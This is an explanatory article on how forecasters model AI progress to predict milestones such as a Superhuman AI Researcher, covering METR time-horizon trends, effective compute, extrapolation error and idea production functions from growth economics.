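# How forecasters model scientific and technical progress to predict when advanced AI will arrive

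## What an AI forecast has to explain

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, which forecasters call a milestone. Most timelines are probability distributions over dates, because few forecasters claim to know the year. Such forecasts go back at least to the 1980s. Forecasters usually start from something measurable that is growing, such as the speed of computers, the scores of AI models on tests or the revenue of AI companies, and estimate when it will pass some threshold. The threshold and the growth rate always depend on a view of how research turns effort into progress, although many forecasters never write theirs down.

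The AI Futures Project is a research group that updates its forecasts every few months. In its November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean AI so good at AI research that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have a team of the world's best researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

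The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave it unusually deep access to the company. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically (though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

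The simplest of the group's calculations extends the recent improvement in AI's research taste (skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results) in a straight line, and it reaches the milestone before the end of 2027. This calculation includes no further speedup from AI. For 2027 to be right, though, progress must continue at the past year's pace, even if the easier ideas run out or experiments outgrow the available computers. The measurements must also track the abilities that research requires, and current methods of building AI must be enough to reach the milestone without a new discovery. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the same evidence and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

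### Milestones and medians

The single year in a headline is usually a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. The median alone doesn't show how widely the forecast is spread. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland put the median for full automation of coding in mid-2032, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it wouldn't arrive before 2085. His forecast therefore extends much further after the median than before it.

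When a distribution is this lopsided, the single most likely year can fall well before the median, and readers often confuse the two. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That was their most likely year when they published it, but their medians were later.

Forecast dates also depend on the milestone chosen. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for an Automated Coder and 2031 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI that a developer would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. By the time of that update, in April, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder had moved to mid-2028. In November the group's forecasters gave a harder milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, between a 35% and a 65% chance of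 arriving before 2028. Such an AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Looser wording spreads the answers much further. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations, though most people would take those for nearly the same event. Mowshowitz lists other events people have in mind when they give a timeline, including the first large effect on the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Two forecasters may therefore give dates ten years apart without disagreeing, because they are predicting different events.

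### What goes into AI progress and what comes out

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) divides advances in AI into hardware (more and better computers) and software (better data, algorithms, code and ways of working). Software advances start with researchers, and the leading companies employ thousands of them. Researchers propose changes to how a model learns, then need computing power for experiments to find out which changes work. Training the final model takes much more computing power, as well as data.

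Any of these inputs can run short. Chan and colleagues estimate that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome this shortage by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. It is unclear how well this works in fields such as biology, where testing an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

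On the output side, software efficiency is the amount of AI performance that a given amount of computing yields. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the standard way of combining it with hardware:

effective compute = software efficiency × physical computing used for training

If better methods make training three times as efficient while the developer also uses four times as much computing, effective compute grows twelvefold.

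This definition only works with a test score, because saying that a new method needs a third of the computing requires saying what the computing is supposed to achieve. The AI Futures Project raised this point in August 2026, when it made the Epoch Capabilities Index the default display for its forecasts. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single score. In the project's model, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. The score for the leading models was 161 and rising by 15 points a year.

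A straight line on such an index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute, and doubling the line's slope squares the annual growth factor. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, gaining points twice as fast would mean it was now growing a hundredfold a year. METR's "about twice as fast" refers to a scale of this sort. Cotra explains that the published part of the evidence compares the year to October 2026 with the previous twelve months on Anthropic's internal version of the index.

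### The arithmetic of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Late in 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $82 billion after one year, $336 billion after two, and about $95 trillion after six, which is most of the world economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes this extrapolation, with a date around the end of 2031, but says there is something silly about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The arithmetic does not show where AI revenue would level off.

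Growth of 4.1-fold a year amounts to a doubling about every six months, and forecasters often prefer to work with the doubling time, because it turns the distance to a milestone into a count:

time to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

The AI Futures Project used this for coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In August Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2 and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. At that rate, it would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in the spring of 2028.

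Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure from the group's full model, adds less than four months, so the exact requirement matters little when growth is fast. The doubling time matters more. Shortening it from five months to 3.5, a figure the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, cuts the wait from 21 months to 15. The present uplift can matter most, because an uplift near 1 leaves an excess near zero. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for the present uplift was 1.04. From there the excess needs almost nine doublings, which take 44 months at five months each. The same formula therefore gives either spring 2028 or spring 2030, depending on how much help engineers are getting now, which they tend to overestimate.

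Elasticity measures how strongly an output responds to one of its inputs: the percentage by which the output rises when that input rises by 1% and the others stay where they are. Cotra works with a simple case in which research labour and computing for experiments are about equally important. Economists call this form a Cobb–Douglas function:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment computing^0.5

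The exponent on labour, 0.5, is its elasticity. Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by a factor of √2, or 41%. Doubling the rate without more computing takes four times the labour.

This greatly affects the November forecast, because software efficiency is only one of the two factors in effective compute. Suppose the other, physical computing, keeps growing at its old pace. For effective compute to grow twice as fast, software efficiency must then grow three times as fast as before if it used to supply half of the growth, and two and a half times as fast if it used to supply two-thirds. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speedup and uses a range of two to three. Squaring that range implies that researchers work four to nine times as fast as before. Cotra then settles on roughly ten, because faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner.

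That conclusion depends heavily on the equal weights, which Cotra chose for simplicity. With an elasticity of 0.3, doubling the rate of software progress would take ten times the labour, even if ideas did not get harder to find.

### Three ways of getting a date

The most direct method is to extend the trend in a measured result, such as test scores or uplift. This ignores whatever caused the trend, so the forecast doesn't account for a coming shortage of computing. A forecaster can instead model how inputs produce outputs, using the growth of labour and computing and an equation that relates them to progress. This ignores every influence left out of the equation. A third method is to estimate the chance that a missing breakthrough arrives, by judging what AI still lacks and how often comparable discoveries occur. This makes little use of the steady gains between breakthroughs.

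Lifland and colleagues used both of the first two methods. They got a date of mid-2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher by extending employees' own reports of uplift, and late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation. Their full model adds the effect of AI on the speed of research. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate of the current speedup, the median date was February 2027. The same body of evidence therefore gives dates more than a year apart, largely because only the full model lets progress feed back into research.

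Breakthroughs appear in these forecasts mostly as a worry. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo wonders whether to model new paradigms as a yearly percentage chance of changing the slope of the trend. He finds it plausible that current AI is limited because it does not keep learning from experience as people do, and because it needs far more data than they do to learn the same thing. Someone who thinks AI must overcome both limitations before it can do research unaided will want to know when that will happen, which cannot be read off a trend in test scores. Kokotajlo doubts that overcoming either one is necessary for AI to speed up AI research dramatically.

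### From brain-scale computing to models of research

The oldest quantitative forecasts used the human brain as their threshold. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations a second the brain performs and projected when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted that this would happen in 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Shane Legg, a computer scientist, used the same approach around 2000, and each predicted the late 2020s. This method combines an estimate of the brain's speed with a trend in hardware. It includes almost nothing about research, and forecasters who use it assume that suitable software will exist at about the same time as the machines.

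Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report changed the question from how much computing it takes to run a brain to how much it takes to train one. Training is measured in total operations rather than operations per second, so the calculation also needs a length of time. As an illustration, if a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, thirty years of experience, or about a billion seconds, comes to about 10^24 operations. Cotra also estimated how fast algorithms were improving and counted the improvement as extra computing, which is how effective compute entered these forecasts. The report's median forecast was 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

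Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept a training requirement of this kind and added an equation for research itself. Davidson split AI hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated how much additional effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. In the model, as AI takes over tasks, the input to research rises, software improves faster, and the next tasks are automated sooner. With Davidson's own settings, the model gave 2040. Epoch AI's later GATE model has the same basic design and gives 2034 with its median settings.

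The AI Futures Project based its forecasts on measurements of AI systems instead of the brain. One of the models published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 extended the trend in time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. That rate is usually 50%, but this model used 80%. The group's models at the time put the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in 2027 to 2028. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 still used time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed to fully automate coding, but it also included computing for experiments and the growing difficulty of software research. With Lifland's median settings, it put the superhuman coder at the end of 2031. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and company revenue as alternative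 ways to estimate the effective compute needed, and gave uplift the most weight.

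## Extending measured trends

The best-known trend in AI forecasting is METR's time horizon. The AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, a claim that Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites and disputes. Much of the measure's appeal comes from its unit, which is human working time. Most people have some idea of what a skilled worker gets done in an hour or a month, whereas a score of 161 on a capability index means little to an outsider.

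### How METR measures the horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR needed tasks of known length, so they started by timing people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they assembled 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, take a software developer a few seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

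Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa and colleagues describe the decline with a logistic curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here t is the length of the task, and the fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Neither number measures how long the AI itself works, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes.

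A 50% chance of success is a low standard for most jobs. Kwa and colleagues also calculated the horizon at 80% success and found it four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Because the logistic curve is symmetrical, the 20% horizon is longer than the 50% horizon by the same factor. If a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and the gap is fivefold, it should succeed on 80% of tasks that take 5.4 hours and 20% of tasks that take 135 hours.

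The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the points. The slope gives the doubling time.

### Doubling times since 2025

When METR first published the results in March 2025, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. A revised version of the paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, which was already well above the trend line.

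METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and roughly doubled the number that take eight hours or more. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at about 196 days. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of that speed came from the change of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. Switching to the new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But progress also sped up on the old tasks, where the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

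In November 2026 METR reported that the horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold when it doubles every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

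The doubling times of seven months, 4.3 months (131 days) and 3.6 months (about 110 days) are good evidence that the horizon has grown faster in recent years than it did before 2023. They do little to show that growth is still speeding up, because they cover different periods and different tasks, and the last is longer than the 89 days that METR found for 2024 onward.

### From a doubling time to a date

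To predict a date, a forecaster also needs a target task length. Kwa and colleagues chose a working month of 167 hours, partly because new employees often take about that long to learn a job well enough to be worth their pay. An AI that could do a month's work might be able to learn the background to a job in the same way. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) extends the trend line to a working year of 2,000 hours.

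From 27 hours, a month's work is log₂(167 ÷ 27), or about 2.6 doublings away. A year's work is 6.2 doublings away. Counting from November 2026:

| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (September 2027) | 18 months (June 2028) |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

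The four dates range from September 2027 to the middle of 2030, though all come from the same measurement of the same models. Raising the target from a month's work to a year's delays the date by 13 months at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one. The doubling time matters more for more distant targets, because switching from the fast rate to the slow one delays the work-month by nine months but the work-year by 21.

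Requiring a higher success rate also makes the forecast date later. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI should succeed 80% of the time on tasks it could do half the time in 2025 once its time horizon has doubled about twice, which would take 14 months at the 2025 rate. If the fast rate holds, two doublings now take about seven months. Even on that trend, AI would not reach 80% success on tasks that take a person a month of work until the first half of 2028, some months after it reaches 50%.

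Kwa and colleagues made the same calculation with the seven-month trend and got a central date of mid-2029 for the work-month. The slow column of the table uses almost the same doubling time but starts from 27 hours, so its date for the work-month is a year earlier. The recent fast growth would therefore have brought the date forward by about a year even if growth now returned to its old pace.

### Extrapolation in other technologies

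Researchers have extended trends in other technologies for decades, and they have checked how well it works. The general form of Moore's law, named after an observation about computer chips, is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. Wright's law, which comes from aircraft manufacturing, links the fall to experience instead. Cost drops by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

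cost ∝ (cumulative production)^−w

The exponent w measures how strongly cost responds to experience. If production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same forecast. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20% and that cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 20% every two years, and a chart of cost against time is as straight as one of cost against production. Their forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes.

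This is probably why Wright's law and Moore's law perform so alike. Nagy and colleagues tested both in 2013 and found that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law not far behind (as quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, and by a similar amount. A line that plots AI horizons against dates is a forecast of Moore's type and has the same weakness, since it can stay straight only while the effort and computing behind it keep growing as before.

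Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

next year's log cost = this year's log cost + drift + random shock

The drift is the trend. The shocks are permanent, so a lucky year lowers cost for good, and the next year starts from the new level. A forecaster who has m years of data estimates the drift as the average yearly change and projects it τ years ahead from the latest value. If shocks in different years are independent and each has variance K², the variance of the forecast's error is

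K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The forecast error has two sources. The first is the τ new shocks between now and the target date, whose variances add up to τK². The second is a slight error in the estimated drift, because the past data contained shocks too. This error is an average of m past shocks, so its variance is K²/m. It repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large, and its variance is τ² times as large.

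For the time horizon, suppose a forecaster in 2025 has six years of data and wants to forecast four years ahead. Suppose also, only for illustration, that growth typically varies from year to year by half a doubling. The variance is 0.25 × (4 + 16/6), or about 1.67, and its square root is 1.29 doublings. A typical error would therefore make the predicted horizon about 2.4 times too long or too short. At seven months per doubling, the forecast would miss the date by nine months.

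If the forecaster uses only the last two years of data because growth seems to have sped up, the variance rises to 0.25 × (4 + 16/2), or 3, and the typical error to 1.73 doublings, a factor of 3.3. Two-thirds of the variance now comes from misjudging the trend. The short doubling times that METR has measured since 2024 have this problem. A short window is the right choice if growth has changed, but it leaves little data for estimating the size of the change, and the resulting error grows with every year of the forecast.

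Farmer and Lafond tested their method on records of 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and comparing them with what happened. After rescaling, the forecast errors followed a single distribution across technologies and forecast lengths. This is good evidence that people can extend technology trends and know roughly how far to trust the result.

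It applies only in part to AI. A price is what a buyer pays, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that shifts when METR changes its tasks. Kwa and colleagues also gave an 80% interval only about two years wide for when AI will reach a time horizon of one work-month. They calculated it by resampling their tasks, runs and models, so it reflects possible error in measuring the past trend, but not new shocks. They acknowledge that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

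### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's standard tasks must be ones a program can score, and real work seldom is. Real work also involves other people, changing circumstances and mistakes with serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness" and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. If that holds for real work, the trend line is too high but has the right slope, and forecasters can correct for it by adding a fixed delay. If the measured horizon is ten times too long, the delay is 3.3 doublings, or about one year at the fast rate and almost two at the slow one.

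The line may also be too high because the people METR timed were new to the code. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors and to the staff who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio applied to the newest models, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who knows the code between 1.5 and 5.4 hours, which is the more relevant range for an employer who wants to replace experienced staff.

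Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the slope is wrong as well. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI performs on their internal work. For the frontier in September 2026, extrapolating METR's chart gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. According to Naam, OpenAI's data put it at about 12 minutes and Google's at about nine. When Naam compares METR's and the companies' results for the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

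A constant 33-fold gap would delay the fast forecast by about a year and a half. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did. If so, the doubling time for real work is longer than METR's, and the delay increases as the forecast extends further ahead.

Naam also lists objections to this comparison. The 26.7-hour figure is converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may not be suitable for that. Anthropic, which has published less, may be further ahead. Real workloads may also contain impossible tasks, which lower the success rate at every length and can drastically shorten an 80% horizon even if the AI does well on the feasible ones. The data also cover only four months, and employees may hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some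 of the improvement. Naam's data are a strong reason not to read 26.7 hours as a description of office work, but they do not yet give a reliable doubling time to replace METR's.

METR has begun to test models on work that is hard to score automatically. In one exercise, METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that models designed to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the recent speedup may not extend to them, since Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds it mainly in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models on those subjects by rewarding correct answers automatically. They cannot easily do so for choosing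 a research direction, which matters a great deal to forecasts of automated research.

### Running out of hard tasks

A benchmark cannot measure the ability of a model that solves nearly all of its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind METR's original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. When METR added longer tasks, it used human timings for only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

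By early March 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is 13 months of progress at the fast rate and longer than the projected time to reach a work-month horizon in the table above. Because estimates for long horizons are this uncertain, Malo and colleagues excluded every model with a horizon above 16 hours from their trend, and found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023.

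METR can write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that even a modest extension, with two people working on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The same design would take 16,700 hours with month-long tasks. With year-long tasks, it would take a hundred working years, and the results would describe models that were long out of date. Forecasters who extend the trend to year-long tasks are therefore predicting a result that nobody is likely to measure in this way.

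The slope has held up better than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This difference is expected, because an error that affects every model equally moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

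ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias that would change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, its estimates of how long those tasks take are too low. The best models' horizons depend on those tasks, so they would also be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

### Hours as a scale for ability

It is also unclear what a doubling of the horizon measures. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down without a scale whose steps are all the same size, like degrees Celsius. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the scale, and no scale for AI ability is known to have equal steps.

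*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a case of this in METR's own data. METR's method assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. The two statisticians dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about two minutes and thirty minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. Their method also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did.

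They then ranked the models by ability without converting it into hours, and after rescaling got almost exactly METR's original points. METR's straight line may therefore show a steady rise in some general ability at software tasks, which hours measure imperfectly. The choice of hours matters most when forecasters extend the line beyond the data. If month-long tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, the horizon will jump from a week to a month with little improvement in the models. If they are far more difficult, the horizon will stall while models keep getting better.

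A forecaster can answer that equal steps are unnecessary. The target, a work-month, is a number of hours, so the forecast needs only the trend in hours to continue, and the horizon has already grown from two seconds to 27 hours, more than fifteen doublings. This is a fair answer to Lewis about the work-month, but it helps less with the milestones in AI timelines, which are about automating jobs. To apply the trend to those, someone has to decide from other evidence how long a horizon an AI needs before a company can do without its engineers.

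### Whether the line should curve upward

Every calculation so far has assumed that doublings take equal time, but some forecasters expect each to take less time than the last. Kwa and colleagues observe that an AI with fully general ability could have an infinite time horizon, because it could do any task that people can, however long. A straight line on a logarithmic chart never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the line must eventually bend upward. Another argument is that later doublings require fewer new skills. A worker moving from one-hour tasks to one-day tasks has to learn to plan, keep track of what is done and recover from mistakes, but someone who can run a six-month project needs few new skills to run a year-long one.

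The effect on dates depends on how far away the target is. Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and that each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more. These are the waits in months:

| Target | 10% less each time | Same time | 10% more each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 17 | 22 | 29 |
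| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 27 | 46 | 87 |

In the column where doublings speed up, the waits form the series 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which sums to 36 months. After that, the horizon is infinite. The speed-up barely changes the wait for a horizon of one work-month, so forecasters will learn little from the next year of measurements about which column is right. It changes the wait for the most distant target by five years.

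An upward curve is one of several explanations that fit the faster growth since 2023 equally well. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the change from threefold to tenfold growth a year to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Developers used very little computing for it at first, so they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the total, that is no longer possible, and growth should return to a slower pace, which the article predicts will happen in 2026 or 2027. In that case, the trend is a line with a temporary steep stretch. Longer tasks could also slow growth, because a model learns little from each attempt when the result takes weeks to arrive.

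Forecasters therefore have to set the curvature of the trend largely by judgment. In the AI Futures Project's model of December 2025, one parameter controls whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effective compute than the last. Changing only that parameter moves the forecast for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

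## Research as a production process

A trend line gives no reason why progress should keep its pace. Economists look for one in the work behind the trend. They treat research somewhat like manufacturing, with researchers and equipment going in and better technology coming out, and they call the equation that links the two an idea production function. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the usual version to AI software:

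(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ

A is software efficiency, and E is research effort, meaning the people, computers and other resources in use at a given time. dA/dt is how fast A grows. Dividing it by A gives a percentage rate, so going from 2 to 3 counts as the same progress as going from 200 to 300. θ is a constant that depends on the units.

### The two exponents in a laboratory

β is the difficulty exponent. Suppose it is 0.5 and a laboratory has made its software four times as efficient. Since 4^(−0.5) is one half, the same team now improves the software at half the percentage rate. The simplest changes are already in the training code, and the next one takes more attempts to find. In absolute terms the team still achieves twice as much as before, because half the percentage rate applies to a base four times as large. "Ideas get harder to find" is therefore a claim about percentages, and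 it can be true even while better tools and knowledge make each researcher more productive.

λ is the parallel-effort exponent, which describes what happens when the laboratory puts more resources to work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies the rate by 2^0.75, or 1.68.

This exponent, λ, is easy to confuse with the elasticity of labour. In Cotra's simple case, that elasticity was 0.5, but λ was 1 because doubling labour and computing together doubled the rate of progress. If λ were 0.75 and the two inputs still mattered equally, each would have an exponent of 0.375, and doubling labour alone would raise the rate by 30% instead of 41%.

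The equation also requires a suitable scale for A. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) advise using the equation when exponentially growing effort should eventually make A grow exponentially too. The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't meet this condition, so a forecaster has to convert its points into effective compute first.

### Romer's constant growth and Jones's objection

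The equation comes from a dispute about economic growth. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, proposed that new designs for products appear at a rate proportional both to the skilled people doing research and to the stock of existing designs:

dA/dt = δ·H·A

H is the amount of skilled labour in research, and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δH, which is the general equation with β = 0 and λ = 1. Any number of people can use an idea at once without using it up, so an engineer today can draw on a century of designs that an equally educated engineer a hundred years ago did not have. Romer assumed that this advantage grows in proportion to A, so a constant amount of research labour sustains exponential growth for ever.

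Romer acknowledged that unlimited growth was more an assumption of his model than a result. The assumption was mathematically convenient, and he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking. Whether they would shrink was an empirical question outside the scope of the theory.

In Romer's model, five times as many researchers produce five times the growth rate, so an economy growing at 2% a year would speed up to 10%. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) argued that the records of industrialized countries contradict this prediction. Jones replaced A in the equation with A^φ, where φ is below 1, so that past discoveries could help new research by less than Romer had assumed, or even hinder it. In the notation used for AI, β is 1 − φ, so Jones's change makes β greater than zero.

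Other economists tried to preserve the result that a constant number of researchers produces steady growth. They proposed that a larger population develops more kinds of products, which leaves the number of researchers per product unchanged. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, showed that this depends on the number of products growing exactly in proportion to the population. If the number of products grows more slowly than the population, each product gets more and more researchers, and growth accelerates as it does in Romer's model. If the number of products grows faster, each product gets less and less research until its productivity stops improving.

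The two explanations have different consequences for AI forecasts. If growing variety is the reason that more researchers have not brought faster growth, a fixed team working on one technology could keep improving it exponentially indefinitely. If Jones is right, the team's progress would slow down. Jones's explanation is more plausible because it requires less of a coincidence, since φ can take any value below 1, but economists can settle the question only by measuring how much research individual technologies need as they improve.

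### Why steady progress takes growing effort

Call the growth rate of software efficiency g, so that g = θ·A^(−β)·E^λ. Growth rates of quantities multiplied together add up, and exponents multiply them. The growth rate of g itself is therefore

growth of g = λ × (growth of E) − β × g

Growing effort pushes g up, and rising difficulty pulls it down. If progress is steady, g does not change and the left side is zero, which gives

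g = (λ/β) × (growth of E)

Software efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as effort, a ratio called the returns to research effort, r. Epoch AI estimates r at about 0.83 for chess software and cites an estimate of 0.32 for the whole US economy. If progress is faster than the steady rate, g falls because difficulty rises faster than effort can offset, and if progress is slower, g rises. So as long as effort grows at a constant rate, progress will settle into a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

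The straight line is consistent with diminishing returns because more people look for ideas each year as ideas get harder to find. Ideas have been getting harder to find all along, so this is no reason to expect the line to bend. It should bend when the growth of research effort changes. On the steady path, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency r times. This has the same form as Wright's law, with cumulative research in place of cumulative production.

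A simpler model, in which β and λ are both zero, also gives a straight line. Technology then improves at a constant rate regardless of research effort, and forecasters who extend a trend without considering effort are in effect assuming this. The two models give the same forecast until the growth of effort changes, and they often cannot be distinguished using past data. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort fits the record of progress significantly better than leaving effort out. When effort and technology both rise smoothly, the date predicts progress about as well as effort does, so this finding does not show that research is useless.

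### When effort stops growing

Suppose that λ is 0.75, β is 0.5 and research effort grows by 60% a year. These values are only illustrative.

- The returns to research effort are 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5.
- Effort grows at a continuous rate of ln 1.6, or 0.47 a year.
- Software efficiency grows at 1.5 × 0.47 = 0.705 a year, which multiplies it by e^0.705, or 2.02, every year.
- After five years it has multiplied by e^(5 × 0.705), or about 34.

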